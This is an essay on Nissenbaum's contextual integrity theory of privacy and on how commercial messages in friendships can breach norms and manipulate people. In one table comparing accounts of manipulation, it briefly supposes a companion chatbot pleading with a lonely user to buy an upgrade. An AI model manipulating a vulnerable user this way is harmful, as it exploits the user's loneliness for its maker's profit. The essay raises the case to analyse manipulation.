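# Contextual integrity and the harm of commercial messages in personal communication

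## What contextual integrity says about privacy

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004 and developed in a 2010 book. Its central claim is that people keep their privacy when information about them moves according to the legitimate norms of the social setting it belongs to, and lose it when the movement breaks those norms. Earlier theories mostly treated privacy as secrecy or as control over information about oneself. Scholars in law and computer science have widely adopted Nissenbaum's theory. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis opposes it but ranks it as perhaps the dominant academic theory of privacy.

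*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) describes patients who expect their physician to keep medical information confidential but accept that the physician may share it with specialists as needed. They would be shocked to learn that the physician had sold the same information to a marketing company. Loss of secrecy doesn't explain what is wrong with the sale, since the patient had already told the physician and the physician tells specialists. Lack of permission seems a better explanation, but the patient may not have approved each specialist either, and a clause in the intake form might have covered the sale. Nobody has to suffer from the sale either, since the patient may get nothing worse than a brochure for a new drug.

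### The puzzle of surveillance in public

Nissenbaum came to the theory through a different problem, surveillance in public by means such as shopper cards and closed-circuit television. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that the prominent theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about it. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, recalls the usual defense of such practices, that other shoppers can see what is in your cart, so you have no privacy interest to assert when a data broker (a firm that compiles and sells records about people) gathers the same facts. That argument is hard to reject for anyone who thinks privacy is secrecy. People were indignant anyway, and Nissenbaum took the indignation as a sign that the theories had left something out.

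Nissenbaum's short essay *Privacy in Context*, which shares its title with her 2010 book, compares a toll collector who takes cash with an electronic toll tag. The driver is on a public road in both cases. The collector doesn't know who the driver is and at most remembers the car's color and roughly when it passed, for a while. The tag sends an identification number to a central database that also holds past trips and credit card details, keeps them permanently and makes them available to many other people. The driver is no more visible on the road than before, but the tag greatly changes who learns what about the driver and on what terms.

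In the same essay, Nissenbaum credits the philosophers James Rachels and Ferdinand Schoeman with recognizing earlier, in different ways, the idea underlying contextual integrity, that norms about personal information vary with the setting. She also cites the old rules of confidentiality in law and medicine as examples of this idea in practice.

Contextual integrity owes a larger debt to the political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Spheres of Justice*, Walzer argued that a society's conventions assign different goods to different spheres, each with its own principle of fairness, as a review in The New York Review of Books explains. Medicine, for example, is a good whose social meaning determines how people should get it. Injustice arises when command of one good brings command of the others, as when money buys political office. Walzer calls this tyranny, and Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's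 Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, reads the ideal behind it as a society in which every citizen is equally free from domination. In 2004 Nissenbaum applied Walzer's argument to information, writing that public surveillance violates contextual integrity and is therefore an injustice "and even tyranny."

On Walzer's view, the physician's sale is wrong because something that belonged to medicine was traded on the market's terms. If contextual integrity rested on that view, a limit on markets would be part of its foundations. But by 2019 Nissenbaum relied less on Walzer. Her restatement of the theory that year cites him alongside the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu and the philosopher John Searle. She adopts their shared view that social life divides into distinct domains, but doesn't commit to any of their theories. Anyone who objects to commerce in friendship simply because it is commerce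 can therefore no longer assume that Walzer's premise is part of contextual integrity.

### Appropriate flow

The 2019 restatement consists of four theses, each building on the one before. The first three describe what privacy is, and the fourth concerns how to judge whether a norm deserves respect.

Nissenbaum argues that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. "Flow" means that information passes from one party to another. She chose the word because it is neutral, whereas "share" or "collect" would imply something about who acted and why. She does not presume that information should be held back. Writers on cryptography often imagine Eve listening in on a conversation between Alice and Bob, and Nissenbaum denies that Eve always violates their privacy.

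This is the main difference between contextual integrity and the view of privacy as secrecy. On Nissenbaum's account, a patient whose physician refers them to a specialist loses no privacy, because the information went where it should. If privacy were secrecy, the patient would be giving up some privacy in exchange for treatment. People talk this way when they say that privacy must be "balanced" against security, convenience or public health. She thinks the secrecy view weakens the moral standing of privacy, because almost anything useful requires information to move, so privacy always seems to be an obstacle.

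Nissenbaum considers a flow of information appropriate if it conforms to the informational norms of its context, or at least does not contravene them. She prefers "norm" to "rule" because rules tend to be explicit and to come from an authority, whereas norms may be unspoken, approximate or local. For example, people expect a friend not to tell others about their troubled marriage, even without a law against it. Many norms also require information to flow. Constituents expect to know how their representatives vote, and tax authorities expect people to report their earnings.

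Nissenbaum's 2004 version of the theory divided these norms into two kinds, which *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) illustrates with friendship. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may reveal in a setting, and friends may talk very openly about politics, feelings and perhaps their sexual histories. Norms of distribution cover where the information may go next, and these are strict in friendship because a friend may not pass those confidences to a third person. Friends can tell each other so much partly because so little of it is passed on, which matters for any business that reads their messages. Nissenbaum later merged the two kinds, after work on a formal version of the theory showed that the type of information and the terms on which it moves play equivalent parts in a norm.

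### What makes a context

Nissenbaum uses "context" to mean a social domain such as health care, education or friendship. Health care, for example, is made up of roles (physician, patient), typical activities (examinations, blood tests), types of information (symptoms, diagnoses) and norms of conduct, usually along with some characteristic institutions. A hospital building is therefore not a context, although most of what happens there belongs to one.

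Purposes have a special place among the parts of a context because they make its activities intelligible. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum imagines a visitor from outer space who reports home on a hospital and describes only the roles and the usual behavior. The audience cannot understand why some people cut others open, or why the others hold still, until the visitor adds that the hospital exists to relieve illness and promote health. In 2019 Nissenbaum regretted not having stressed this enough and wrote that such aims and values define the essence of a context. She also granted that they are its most contested part. People who agree that medicine should cure disease still disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure, or whether physicians should steer their patients' choices.

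The definition of context matters in practice because companies have offered others. In 2012 the Obama White House proposed a privacy bill of rights under which firms would use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which people gave it. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, Nissenbaum (2015) sorts the rival readings that followed, which took context to mean a technical platform, an industry, or a business model. If a firm's business model defines the context, the firm's own practices set the standard for judging it, so it can hardly fail. She argues that only reading context as a social domain offers more than business as usual. On this reading, when two friends write to each other through a messaging app, the context is their friendship, not the app, whoever owns the servers, though the owner also has a commercial relationship with each of them.

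Contextual integrity remains weak on how an analyst should decide which context governs and what that context is for. James Rule, one of the critics Diamantis lists, doubts that even conscientious analysts would reach the same conclusions from the same facts. Nissenbaum has conceded part of this. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) reported progress on deriving norms from a context's purpose but said that more work was needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes. This hardly matters for medicine, but it matters more for friendship because nobody wrote down its purposes.

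### Five parameters, and the physician again

A complete informational norm has five parts, and so does a complete description of a flow:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the type of information;
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes.

Subjects, senders and recipients matter for their roles, such as patient, friend or investor, and not only as named individuals. Transmission principles, the least familiar part of the framework, include confidentiality, which bars the recipient from passing the information on, as well as consent, notice, legal compulsion, purchase and sale. Under reciprocity, information runs both ways, as it does between friends but not between patient and physician. Another principle is desert, where the recipient deserves the information. Nissenbaum suggests, for example, that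 people might deserve to know whether their lovers are HIV positive.

The physician case is much clearer when all five parts are specified. In the referral that patients accept, the physician sends the patient's symptoms to a specialist, in confidence and for treatment. We can then change one part of this referral at a time, keeping the others fixed.

| Parameter | In the referral | One change | Does the flow still fit the norm? |
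| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The patient | Another of the physician's patients, who has no link to the specialist | No |
| Sender | The physician | The patient, in person | Yes |
| Recipient | A specialist | A marketing company | No |
| Type of information | Symptoms | Salary and investments | No |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | For a price | Doubtful |

Nissenbaum's marketing case changes both the recipient and the transmission principle. If the physician gave the file to the marketing company for free, patients would presumably still object, so the money cannot be the whole of the wrong. If the physician charged the specialist for the file, the information would still reach someone who will treat the patient, and the objection would be weaker. It would probably come down to a suspicion that the physician chose this specialist for the fee. The wrong therefore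 seems to lie mostly in who receives the file, and the sale makes it worse.

Yet a marketing company can be a proper recipient of health information. A patient who writes to a drug company for a free sample tells it their diagnosis, and nobody's privacy suffers. Whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the combination of all five parts, so Nissenbaum insists that an analyst specify each one and calls a description that omits any of them incomplete and ambiguous. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) make the same criticism of privacy frameworks that consider only the type of data.

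The exercise shows where the breach occurs, assuming that patients hold the norm. It does not establish why anyone should respect that norm.

### Why control is not enough

Most privacy policies on the internet are based on the idea that privacy is control over information about oneself, which is more plausible than the secrecy view. A company tells users what it does with personal data, they agree or go elsewhere, and this choice is supposed to protect their privacy.

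Nissenbaum replies that control by the subject is one transmission principle among many. Some norms make a flow of information depend on the subject's consent, but others do not. A witness under oath has to answer questions, and a physician may have to report a communicable disease to public health officials even if the patient objects. Neither violates privacy if the norms of the context are legitimate, whereas a control theorist has to describe both as losses of privacy outweighed by other considerations.

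Consent also means less in practice than its defenders suppose. Nissenbaum describes a "transparency paradox": a privacy notice that sets out every flow is too long for anyone to read, but one short enough to read leaves out the details that would change a person's mind. She accepts that surgical consent forms have value even though patients sign them without grasping the risks, but she attributes this to the institutions around the form. Patients agree to surgery because they trust the physician's training, the certifying boards and the oversight of colleagues, whereas people online have only the agreement to rely on.

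A medical intake form might include a clause that permits the sale of the patient's records. If the patient's signature is free and informed, someone who equates privacy with control has no grounds to object. Nissenbaum can still ask whether the norms of health care allow a signature to authorize that sale. Sometimes they may. She does not rule out procedural requirements such as consent, but the norms of each context determine what consent can permit. This makes the theory stricter than the control view in principle, though it is hard to say in advance how much stricter it is in a given case.

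### The norms as a formula

In 2006 Nissenbaum and three computer scientists turned part of the theory into logic. Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, wanted to state norms of transmission precisely enough for a computer to check whether a given transmission complied, and showed that their model could express much of the privacy law that governs American health care, finance and children's websites. They divided norms into positive ones, under which information may flow *if* some condition holds, and negative ones, under which it may flow *only if* some condition holds. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, later wrote the combination in one line. With P for the conditions of the positive norms that apply to a flow and N for those of the negative norms, the flow is acceptable exactly when this is true:

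(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ) ∧ (N₁ ∧ N₂ ∧ … ∧ Nₘ)

The sign ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and," so at least one positive norm must allow the flow, and the flow must breach no negative norm. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) point out in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws* that negative norms therefore take precedence, so a flow that breaches one is not allowed, however many positive norms permit it.

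American health privacy law contains both kinds of norm. A positive norm allows a provider to disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm allows a provider to disclose psychotherapy notes only with the patient's authorization, apart from a few exceptions. A physician who sends ordinary test results to a specialist for treatment satisfies the formula. If the physician sends psychotherapy notes without authorization and no exception applies, the disclosure violates the negative norm, so the formula is false even though the positive norm is still satisfied.

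The marketing sale fails for another reason. Datta and colleagues work through a simplified policy that allows health information to go to another party only if that party is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented beforehand. The marketing company is not the patient's doctor, so the policy does not permit the sale unless the patient agreed to it earlier. No separate prohibition on selling to marketers is needed.

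Nissenbaum's own statements differ on how to treat a flow that no positive norm covers. Under the formula, such a flow is unacceptable. Under the 2019 wording, a flow is appropriate if it at least does not contravene the norms, so the same flow would be allowed. *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, the current online glossary by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, treats the absence of a norm as a gap that calls for further evaluation. The three versions will seldom lead to different verdicts in medicine, which has many norms. They differ on new practices with few settled norms, such as companion chatbots, where the choice of version can determine the verdict before anyone has looked at the facts. The glossary's version seems the most defensible because it neither rejects a practice for being new nor accepts it without evaluation.

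The logic also depends heavily on purpose. A computer can look up who sent what to whom, but Anupam Datta and colleagues rely on a human expert to judge whether a message was really sent for medical treatment. Purpose is not one of the five parameters, and Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth, for the use of information, because American health and financial privacy rules mention use so often. In 2019 she said she was increasingly persuaded. She was worried about company takeovers, which can give a buyer data that the two firms could not lawfully have exchanged.

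Advertising is a more ordinary case of the same difficulty. A firm that carries people's messages already has them, so if it reads them to choose an advertisement to show the writer, the information may never reach anyone new. An analyst using the five parameters can still object by counting the firm's advertising business as a separate recipient, or by arguing that the writer shared the messages on condition that the firm only deliver them. Both objections are reasonable, but each adds an unstated limit on how the firm may use the information. The five parameters don't apply to an advertisement that uses no personal information, even if it appears in the middle of a conversation between friends.

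## How a broken norm becomes a harm

Comparing a flow of information with the informational norms of its context can show that the flow breaks them, but not that the breach is bad. Nissenbaum's fourth thesis addresses that question. She imagines the U.S. Census Bureau giving raw data to the immigration service, or a priest telling a third party what a congregant confessed. Both disclosures break norms, and she calls them prima facie violations, which count as wrong unless further evaluation justifies them.

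She has two reasons for not condemning every breach outright. Technology keeps producing new flows of information, and many of them are highly beneficial. A theory that always upheld existing norms would also be purely descriptive, with no way to tell a good norm from a bad one.

The analyst first considers interests, or who gains and who loses from the flow. Losses include identity theft and embarrassment, as well as subtler harms such as helplessness or less control over how close to be to other people. The analyst then considers ethical and political values such as fairness, freedom of speech and autonomy, and finally contextual ends, which Nissenbaum thinks most privacy debates leave out. In a dispute over medical records, for example, both sides weigh people's interests but don't consider how the flow affects medicine. One side cites discrimination and shame, while the other cites employers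 who want healthy recruits, marketers with a new drug to sell, or even dating site users who want robust partners.

### The procedure in its current form

The online glossary by Nissenbaum and Yan Shvartzshnaider turns all this into five steps. The analyst identifies the context, describes the flow using the five parameters, identifies the norms that apply, compares the flow with them and, if necessary, evaluates the practice. The comparison has three possible outcomes:

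- conformance, where the flow fits the norms and the analysis ends;
- breach, where the flow departs from a norm and the analyst goes on to evaluate it;
- lacuna, where no norm covers the flow and the analyst also goes on to evaluate it.

*A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) illustrates an older version of the procedure with fitness trackers, and the example also suits the version used here. A patient who shows the tracker's readings to a physician in confidence follows the norms of health care. The physician would breach those norms by forwarding the readings to the patient's employer. If the tracker's maker streams the readings to the physician's office day and night, there may be no norm to apply, since physicians used to see such readings only during a visit or a hospital stay. The analyst would then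 ask whether the stream catches heart trouble early, who could use it against the patient, whether it leaves the patient free to ignore medical advice, and whether it makes people healthier or makes them avoid their physicians.

In her 2010 book, Nissenbaum asked analysts to compare a new practice with an older one. By 2019 she had dropped this requirement because she had found so many practices with no sensible precursor. An analyst may now describe an information flow and then directly assess how it affects interests, values and ends.

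Many people who use the theory never reach the evaluation. The last four of the older procedure's nine steps were evaluative, and Kumar and colleagues report that research on human-computer interaction has mostly stopped before them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, make a similar complaint about nine works that apply the theory to language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some of those works equate breaking a law with violating privacy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy.

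*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) discusses AI systems with a lasting memory, which may draw on something a user told them in one setting when drafting an email to the user's colleague. The paper finds "the precise nature of the harm" in this departure from the norms of the original setting. But breaking a norm is not enough to make anyone worse off. The colleague may never see the information, or the user may be glad that the system remembered it.

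### The argument from medical trust

Nissenbaum's clearest account of that something concerns medical confidentiality. Set out as premises, with the application to marketers made explicit, her argument is this:

1. If patients fear that medical information will reach the wrong parties, some of them will lie to their physicians, move from doctor to doctor or not seek advice at all.
2. Patients who do these things put their own health at risk, and other people's health too, as when an infection goes untreated.
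3. The purpose of health care is to relieve illness and promote health.
4. So a practice that makes patients fear such leaks damages the purpose of health care.
5. Selling patients' records to marketers makes patients fear such leaks.
6. So selling the records damages the purpose of health care, and it is wrong unless other interests and values justify it.

The argument doesn't depend on how much any one patient minds. Even someone who wouldn't mind a marketer having their file has a stake in whether their neighbors get treated for tuberculosis. The same argument can also justify disclosure. Nissenbaum thinks the purposes of health care may support giving information to public health officials against a patient's wishes, because it helps trace toxic chemicals or contain a disease. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) goes further and reads the theory as implying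 that it would violate privacy if patients couldn't tell their doctors about their health.

The same reasoning applies outside medicine. In her 2011 essay, Nissenbaum quotes Andrew Mellon, the Treasury secretary, who said in 1925 that the government could rely on most taxpayers' good faith because they knew their disclosures would go no further. She argues similarly that citizens who write to a politician's website will be guarded if they expect the politician to pass on their views for money or favors.

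Nissenbaum's argument has two weak points. First, she offers no data for the claim that fearful patients lie or stay away. The claim is plausible, but the size of the harm depends on how many patients do so and after what sort of leak. Second, the damage comes from the fear rather than the sale, so a physician who sells one file in secret frightens nobody. The argument therefore supports having a norm of confidentiality, but it counts against a particular breach only to the extent that the breach, or others like it, may become known.

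### A parallel argument for friendship

James Rachels, whom Nissenbaum counts among her forerunners, provided most of the ideas needed for a similar argument about friendship. His 1975 essay *Why privacy is important* connects people's control over who has access to them, and to information about them, with their ability to have different sorts of relationships with different people. Malloggi (2017), in *The Value of Privacy for Social Relationships*, retells Rachels's example of a businessman who is playful with friends, respectful toward his mother, and different again with his child and his employees. Rachels denied that such a man is wearing masks. We associate each relationship with a fairly definite pattern of behavior, which includes what people tell each other. Santa Clara University's *Why we care about privacy* gives the example of telling a friend things one would not tell a casual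 acquaintance, or a spouse things one would not tell an employer.

The parallel argument then has four steps:

1. Friendship depends on friends telling each other things that they do not tell other people.
2. If people fear that what they tell a friend will reach others, some of them will tell their friends less.
3. Friends who hold back know and trust each other less, and trust and closeness are among the purposes of friendship.
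4. So a practice that makes people fear such leaks damages the purposes of friendship, and it is wrong unless other interests and values justify it.

Rachels based his argument on control, which Nissenbaum rejects as a definition of privacy. The argument still holds without the idea of control, because friends only need to be able to rely on their words going where they expect.

Two other philosophers whom Malloggi discusses strengthen this argument. Charles Fried held that love, friendship and trust could not exist without privacy. He gave the example of people on parole who must wear a monitor. We don't trust them, and they have no reason to trust us. Robert Gerstein observed that people take part in an intimate exchange without watching it from outside, but may start to watch it once they become aware of an observer. If Gerstein is right, the damage to a friendship can begin before anything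 said in confidence has leaked.

Confidentiality in medicine is a means to health, which researchers can measure separately. Candor between friends is both a means to closeness and part of it, so a breach that makes friends less candid harms the friendship more directly than a breach of confidentiality harms health. However, nobody can check this claim against a measure like the death rate.

It also makes the first step easier to dispute. The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman objected in 1976 that intimacy comes from caring about each other and not from trading information, since a patient may tell a psychoanalyst things that no friend has heard. This is a fair objection to measuring friendship by the number of secrets exchanged, but it weakens the point about trust less, because people who care about each other still expect each other not to pass on what they confide.

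The argument applies most directly to a friend who gossips. A company that carries the messages is outside the friendship, and only evidence about people's behavior can show whether they share less with their friends because of it.

### Breach, wrong and harm

Both arguments link a practice to damage in a whole context, but this does not mean that each breach harms the person whose information moved. Breaching a norm means departing from it. Wronging a person means treating them in a way that gives them a justified complaint. Harming a person, in the ordinary sense, means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been. These often occur together, but each can occur without one of the others.

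| Case | Does it break a norm? | Does it wrong anyone? | Does it leave anyone worse off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A physician sells a patient's file. The patient finds out and stops seeing physicians. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A physician sells a patient's file to a marketer who never uses it. The patient never finds out. | Yes | Yes | No, on most views |
| A woman tells a friend in confidence about her chest pains. The friend tells her husband, who gets her to a hospital in time. | Yes | Disputed | No |
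| In a town where employers have always asked women whether they plan to have children, an employer asks and then hires a man. | No | Yes | Yes |

An undiscovered breach can leave its victim worse off. Rachels quotes a scene from a novel by John Barth in which Jake Horner and Rennie approach the house where her husband, Joe, is alone, and Jake suggests spying on him. Rachels uses the scene to show that people keep some things private to avoid embarrassment. Joe can't be embarrassed by something he never hears about, but he is still worse off if what Rennie sees lowers her opinion of him. The patient's file that nobody uses has no such effect, so only someone who thinks that secrecy is itself part of a person's welfare would say that the patient is worse off.

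The argument from medical trust doesn't explain why the patient still has a complaint, since this patient suspects nothing and keeps seeing the physician. Nissenbaum could reply that her procedure evaluates practices, not single acts, and that a practice of secret sales will eventually be discovered. Most such practices probably will be, but this reply makes the wrong depend on the risk of discovery. A better explanation is that the physician deceived the patient, who kept confiding because of a promise the physician had already broken. Nissenbaum's evaluation can include this among its ethical values. But then a principle about deception explains why the sale was wrong, and the broken norm only shows what the patient was relying on.

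The friend who reports the chest pains raises a different difficulty. According to *When PETs misbehave* (2023), an analysis of privacy-enhancing technologies, whether a breach violates privacy depends, among other things, on whether it promotes the ends and values of its context. Where a norm undermines those ends, breaking it benefits society. On this reading, the friend did not violate the woman's privacy, because telling the husband saved her life and left nobody worse off. Yet the woman had asked her not to tell, and might reasonably expect an apology or at least an explanation. Nissenbaum's evaluation gives one overall judgment for or against a practice, so it does not obviously account for a justified breach that still gives someone a complaint.

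The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove start from the harm instead of the norm. *Privacy Harms* (2022) responds to American courts that dismiss privacy suits because the plaintiff can't show a harm the court recognizes. It sorts privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms include manipulation, thwarted expectations, lack of control and failure to inform people.

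Many of these harms would count among the interests and values in Nissenbaum's evaluation, but Citron and Solove count them even when no norm is broken. The employer who asks about children causes a discrimination harm even though custom allows the question. They also list manipulation as a harm in its own right, whereas an analyst following Nissenbaum's procedure considers it only after finding a breach or a lacuna. Their relationship harms come close to the argument from Rachels, but they consist mainly of lost trust between particular people, while his argument concerns friendship in general.

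The secret sale shows a drawback of such a broad list. The patient loses no money, health or reputation, but the sale thwarts the patient's expectations, so Citron and Solove would count it as harmful. That may help a plaintiff in court. But norms consist largely of expectations, so if thwarting an expectation is enough for harm, almost every breach is harmful by definition, including the one that got the woman to the hospital. Keeping a person's complaint separate from their loss is more useful for finding out how much contextual integrity explains.

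### Why consent does not settle the matter

A patient who freely and knowingly agrees to the sale of their file has little ground to complain that the physician wronged them, but their consent cannot waive other people's losses. In the argument from medical trust, if clinics sold records whenever a form allowed it, wary patients might stay away and infect others. The difficulty is greater in friendship, because one person's messages are full of another person's confidences, and perhaps only one of them has accepted the terms of the service. Nissenbaum makes the general point that privacy norms sustain social institutions as well as protecting individuals, and she notes that Benjamin Franklin insisted on privacy for the U.S. mail for both reasons.

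She also doubts that people online know what they are agreeing to. Her transparency paradox, that a notice cannot be both complete and readable, is especially severe for behavioral advertising, in which firms choose advertisements based on a record of what someone does online. She guesses that only a handful of experts could fully explain where the data goes, and that most owners of websites carrying such advertisements could not. Any such explanation would soon be out of date, since new firms and contracts keep appearing. Companies also reserve the right to change their policies, so a careful user would have to read each policy repeatedly.

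Some critics want to repair this system by asking people to opt in instead of letting them opt out, or by shortening policies to something like a nutrition label. Nissenbaum replies that a label would not tell people who a company's partners are or what those partners have promised to do with the data. She also questions how free the choice is when refusing may cut a person off socially or financially. But she allows that notice and consent may be the best approach available until online services have safeguards like those that support consent to surgery.

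A defender of consent could accept all of this and still ask about the rare user who understands the terms and agrees. Overruling that user for their own good would be paternalistic, and the transparency paradox doesn't justify it, because this user has understood the details. Nissenbaum can still appeal to contextual ends, but these support overruling the user only if the practice affects other people or the context as a whole.

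### Does the theory protect whatever is customary?

The employer who asks women about children follows the town's custom, so the current procedure ends before anyone evaluates the question. Critics have raised this difficulty in general terms. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) argues that, because the theory defines appropriate flows by norms, it cannot show that an established behavior violates privacy. In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) points out that norms may last because they suit the powerful, and that a technology can worsen an existing injustice without breaking any norm.

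Nissenbaum admits that her approach is conservative. She presumes in favor of established norms because she thinks they reflect a settled accommodation of different people's interests and of social and contextual ends. She anticipates the objection that this is naive, and that practices become established because powerful people favor them. If so, she hopes her evaluation is as likely as any other to expose "the tyranny of convention."

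The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill extends contextual integrity beyond privacy in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change* (2022). She defends a similar presumption as a form of caution. A norm may serve a purpose we have overlooked, so we should understand why it exists before we remove it. Van de Poel has some sympathy with this but replies that changing norms too slowly can be more dangerous, as with climate change.

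Nissenbaum's reply works when someone breaks the norm. If a woman in that town refuses to answer the employer's question, an analyst would have to evaluate her refusal against the custom, and would very likely find the custom less fair. But if every applicant answers, there is no breach and nothing prompts an evaluation. Nissenbaum's 2019 article suggests a remedy, since it lets an analyst evaluate a practice without comparing it with an older one. Extending that to customs would mean giving up the glossary's rule that the analysis ends once a practice is found to conform. This seems worth doing, although verdicts would then depend less on norms and more on interests, values and contextual ends.

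Diamantis argues that a company can also change a norm in small steps, moving from data practices that people accept to ones they would have rejected, without ever departing far enough from the current norm to provoke a challenge. Nissenbaum conceded in her 2010 book that the framework appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice." Diamantis expects lawsuits to make this worse if courts adopt the theory. A company can slightly alter a practice that a court wrongly forbids and try again, and if a court wrongly permits a practice, people get used to it and the norm moves. Diamantis grants, however, that every rival theory may be worse. Contextual ends give Nissenbaum a partial defense, because they probably change more slowly than habits. People may get used to software that reads their messages and still think that friends should be able to trust each other.

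That defense only helps if the analysis reaches contextual ends, and Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, shows how it might not. Nissenbaum compared web searches to library searches, where the norm is strict confidentiality, and concluded that search companies should keep people's queries confidential. Prégent notes that newspapers and television news are also public sources of knowledge, but their norm is open access. An analyst who started from them might find no broken norm and stop there. The maker of a companion chatbot could likewise compare it to a television show, where advertisements are normal, rather than to a friend. Treating such a product as a lacuna from the start would prevent this, because the analyst would then have to evaluate it whatever it resembles.

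## How commercial influence can damage autonomy

Autonomy is a person's capacity to make choices for reasons that are their own. Nissenbaum counts it among the values an analyst weighs after finding a breach or a lacuna, but she defines a privacy violation only in terms of flows of personal information. So a practice can violate privacy without affecting autonomy, as when a physician sells a file to a marketer who never uses it. The reverse can happen too. Suppose a mattress company secretly pays Ana to recommend its mattress to all her friends. Ana tells the company nothing about them, so she doesn't violate their privacy. Yet her friend Ben may buy the mattress because he takes her recommendation for honest advice.

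A critic who thinks Ana has damaged Ben's autonomy needs an argument that doesn't depend on a broken informational norm, such as the one Nissenbaum co-wrote in 2019.

### Manipulation as hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) try to explain what people were angry about when they complained of manipulation online. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was influencing them.

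Someone who wants their partner to clean the house could point out that it is the partner's turn. This is persuasion, because it offers a reason that the partner can assess. A serious enough threat is coercion, because it leaves only one reasonable option. In both cases the partner knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues' example of manipulation is to lie that the partner's mother is coming to visit. The partner then decides rationally, but based on a false belief. A manipulator can also play on guilt or desire, or exploit a bias such as the tendency to copy other people.

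On this account, autonomy requires that people be competent to think through their choices and act on them, and that they be able, on reflection, to endorse their reasons as authentically their own. Hidden influence threatens both. Ben believes he is acting on a friend's honest opinion, and he might disown that reason if he learned of the payment, even though he may have already wanted a new mattress and may sleep well on this one.

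Susser and colleagues locate the harm of manipulation in how a person decides rather than in the outcome. They imagine a benevolent manipulator who secretly gets someone to eat better and exercise. That person becomes healthier but no longer understands their own behavior. On this view, financial losses such as overpaying are real but secondary. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm, though a greater benefit, such as saving a life, can justify it.

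The argument does not need the claim that manipulation always harms. Someone manipulated into becoming healthier is worse off only if governing oneself is part of a good life, and some people will deny that it is. They could still agree that the manipulator wronged this person, who can justifiably complain about being secretly steered.

Not all advertising is manipulative by this definition. An advertisement with a doctor's contact details on a health website probably isn't. But Susser and colleagues would condemn showing a psychiatrist's advertisements to people suspected of having depression, at the hours when they are thought to feel worst. They also worry about an advertisement that appears while someone is chatting with friends, because it divides the person's attention between the conversation and a purchase. This example fits their definition less well because, although distraction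 may lead to worse decisions, the person can see the advertisement and knows what it is for.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, some as pressure that falls short of coercion, and some as trickery, which is closest to the account above. The first two definitions allow for open manipulation. Moti Gorin describes an employee who openly tries to get a co-worker, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion. Because manipulation can be open, Michael Klenk concludes that the mark of a manipulator is carelessness, in the sense that manipulators choose whatever works and don't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons.

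Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at hidden influence. They reason that once people know someone is trying to influence them, they can take it into account, and the decision remains theirs. This reasoning doesn't settle Gorin's case, because the co-worker may see exactly what her rival is doing and still be unable to discount it.

The two accounts give different verdicts on commercial messages:

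| Message | Manipulation as hidden influence | Manipulation as careless influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A labeled advertisement gives a doctor's contact details on a health website. | No | No |
| A labeled loan advertisement appears when someone's messages show that they are desperate for money. | Partly, since the reason for the timing is hidden | Yes, if the lender cares only whether it works |
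| A companion chatbot openly pleads with a lonely user to buy an upgrade. | No | Probably |
| Ana, secretly paid, gives Ben accurate and complete reasons to buy the mattress. | Yes | Doubtful |

Even if manipulation must be hidden, a clearly labelled advertisement may therefore still be manipulative. The label tells people that they are looking at an advertisement, but Susser and colleagues think people also need to know who is trying to influence them, how, and why. A label is enough for the doctor's contact details because there is nothing else to reveal. The loan advertisement would also need a notice that the lender chose this moment because of what the person had written.

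Klenk's account is better suited to the pleading chatbot, whose maker hides nothing, and the hidden-influence account to Ana, who gives Ben good reasons when he doesn't know why she is giving them. Cases like Ana's are central to advertising in friendship, so the hidden-influence account is more useful here, though it doesn't show that labeled advertisements are harmless.

### How an advertiser borrows a friend's role

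Ben uses the setting to decide how to take a remark. If a salesperson in a shop tells him "this mattress fixed my back," he checks the price and reads some reviews, because he knows that the speaker earns a living by selling mattresses. If Ana says the same thing over dinner, he checks much less, because he assumes that she wants him to sleep well.

Marketing research supports the idea that scrutiny depends on recognizing a sales pitch. *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) draws on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a 1994 theory that people become more skeptical when they know someone is trying to persuade them. An advertisement they can't recognize doesn't trigger this skepticism. The payment changes neither Ana's words nor the dinner-table setting, so Ben gives her sales pitch the light scrutiny he thinks a friend's advice needs.

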